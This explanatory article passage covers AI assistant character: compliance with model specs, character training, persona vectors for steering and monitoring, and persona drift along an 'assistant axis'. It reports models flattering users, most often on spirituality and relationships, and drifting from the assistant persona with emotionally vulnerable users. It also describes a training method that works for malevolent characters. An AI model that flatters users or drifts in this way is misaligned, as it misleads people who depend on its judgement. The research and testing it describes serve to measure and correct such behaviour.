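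Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI tested six of its models against its Model Spec and found overall compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These results predate the October version. An overall rate also hides when a model goes wrong, a weakness that Mischel and Shoda saw in averaged personality scores. Anthropic's 2026 study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance shows more about where problems occur. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described those two subjects as exceptions.

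A character can also change when the developer updates the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in January 2026 the company rewrote the personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists an October update to GPT-6 that reduced "overly flattering language" for people on the free and cheapest plans, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the main GPT-6 model unchanged. So for a time, how much ChatGPT flattered users could depend on which plan they had. Developers would do well to rerun the paired tests after every update, on every version available to users.

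### Training a character

The simplest way to give a model a character is to describe it in the system prompt. The description takes little work to write and is easy to change, but a determined user can often persuade the model to drop the character. Character training instead changes the model itself.

*Open Character Training* (2025) describes a three-stage method. First, the researchers write a short constitution by hand, describing the character they want. It might include a line such as "I tell people when I think they are mistaken, and I do it kindly." Next, they apply direct preference optimisation to pairs of replies where one fits the constitution better. Finally, the model writes about its own character, and the researchers fine-tune it on that text. This last stage is meant to teach the model more about the character than it could learn from examples of single replies.

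The researchers trained 11 characters into three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters produced by a system prompt or by steering the model's internal activity. The training lowered scores on common tests of general ability only slightly or not at all.

That is encouraging, but the tests of ability don't measure flexibility. A model that has learned to resist "drop the act and be yourself" may also resist "please stop joking, my father has just died". It could easily learn to treat the second request, which is a reason to behave differently, as another attack on the character. Test pairs in which the answer *should* change would reveal whether it has.

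The method also does not favour good characters. The 11 characters included a humorous one and a deeply caring one, but the same procedure worked for a malevolent one too. The results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind the leading assistants, and larger models may respond differently.

### Tracking character inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which determine what it writes next. Some character traits correspond to directions in these numbers, and a developer who finds a trait's direction can monitor or adjust that trait without retraining the model.

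Chen and colleagues introduced a way of finding such directions, called persona vectors, in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. For sycophancy, the researcher gets the model to answer questions once in a sycophantic way and once in the opposite way, and compares the activations:

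Persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To change how strongly the model shows the trait, the developer adds a multiple of the vector while the model is writing:

New activations = old activations + α × persona vector

A negative α suppresses the trait. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) in sycophantic replies and (1, 2) in the others. The persona vector would be the difference, (4, 0). If the activations during a new reply were (4, 3), an α of −0.5 would change them to (2, 3), making the reply less sycophantic but otherwise the same. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, and the pattern is rarely this simple.

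Developers can also use the same vector to monitor a conversation. If the activations move further in the sycophantic direction as the conversation goes on, this can warn the developer, possibly before the replies become obviously worse. One group of researchers made ten vectors, for the high and low ends of each of the Big Five personality traits, and found that they could add them together to control several traits at once.

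Chen and colleagues found that strong steering against a trait in a finished model could lower its scores on a general knowledge test. They got better results by steering *towards* the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the training data didn't have to push the model in that direction, and then removing the vector. This preserved more of the model's general ability.

Suppressing a persona vector can also impair the model's judgement, because the vector contains everything that differed between the two sets of replies. If the sycophantic replies were also warmer, suppressing the vector will make the model colder. If they agreed with the user more often, the model may become reluctant to agree with users who are right. A steered model could pass the chef's test and still argue with a cook who correctly says the rice should be thrown away.

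*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the same approach to a model's character as a whole. It identifies a direction that separates the model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play, and measures the model's position along it. That position was "somewhat fragile". Users could deliberately push the model away from the assistant end, but it also drifted in some ordinary conversations, most often when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature.

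This finding is awkward because people in distress are those who most need an assistant that keeps its judgement. The researchers steadied the models by keeping their activations within a set range along the axis, with little or no loss on capability tests. Unlike constant steering, this method changes the activations only when they leave that range, much like a leash in a style controller.

Distance along the axis is only indirect evidence of bad judgement. A model that plays a pirate at a child's request should move away from its usual persona, and one that sounds like an assistant can still tell the chef what he wants to hear. Measuring this distance is more useful alongside a direct check of the model's answers. A developer could ask about the rice in the first message of one conversation and after sixty friendly messages, none about food, in another. If the model is more willing to call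 the rice safe in the second conversation, its judgement has drifted, wherever it is on the axis.
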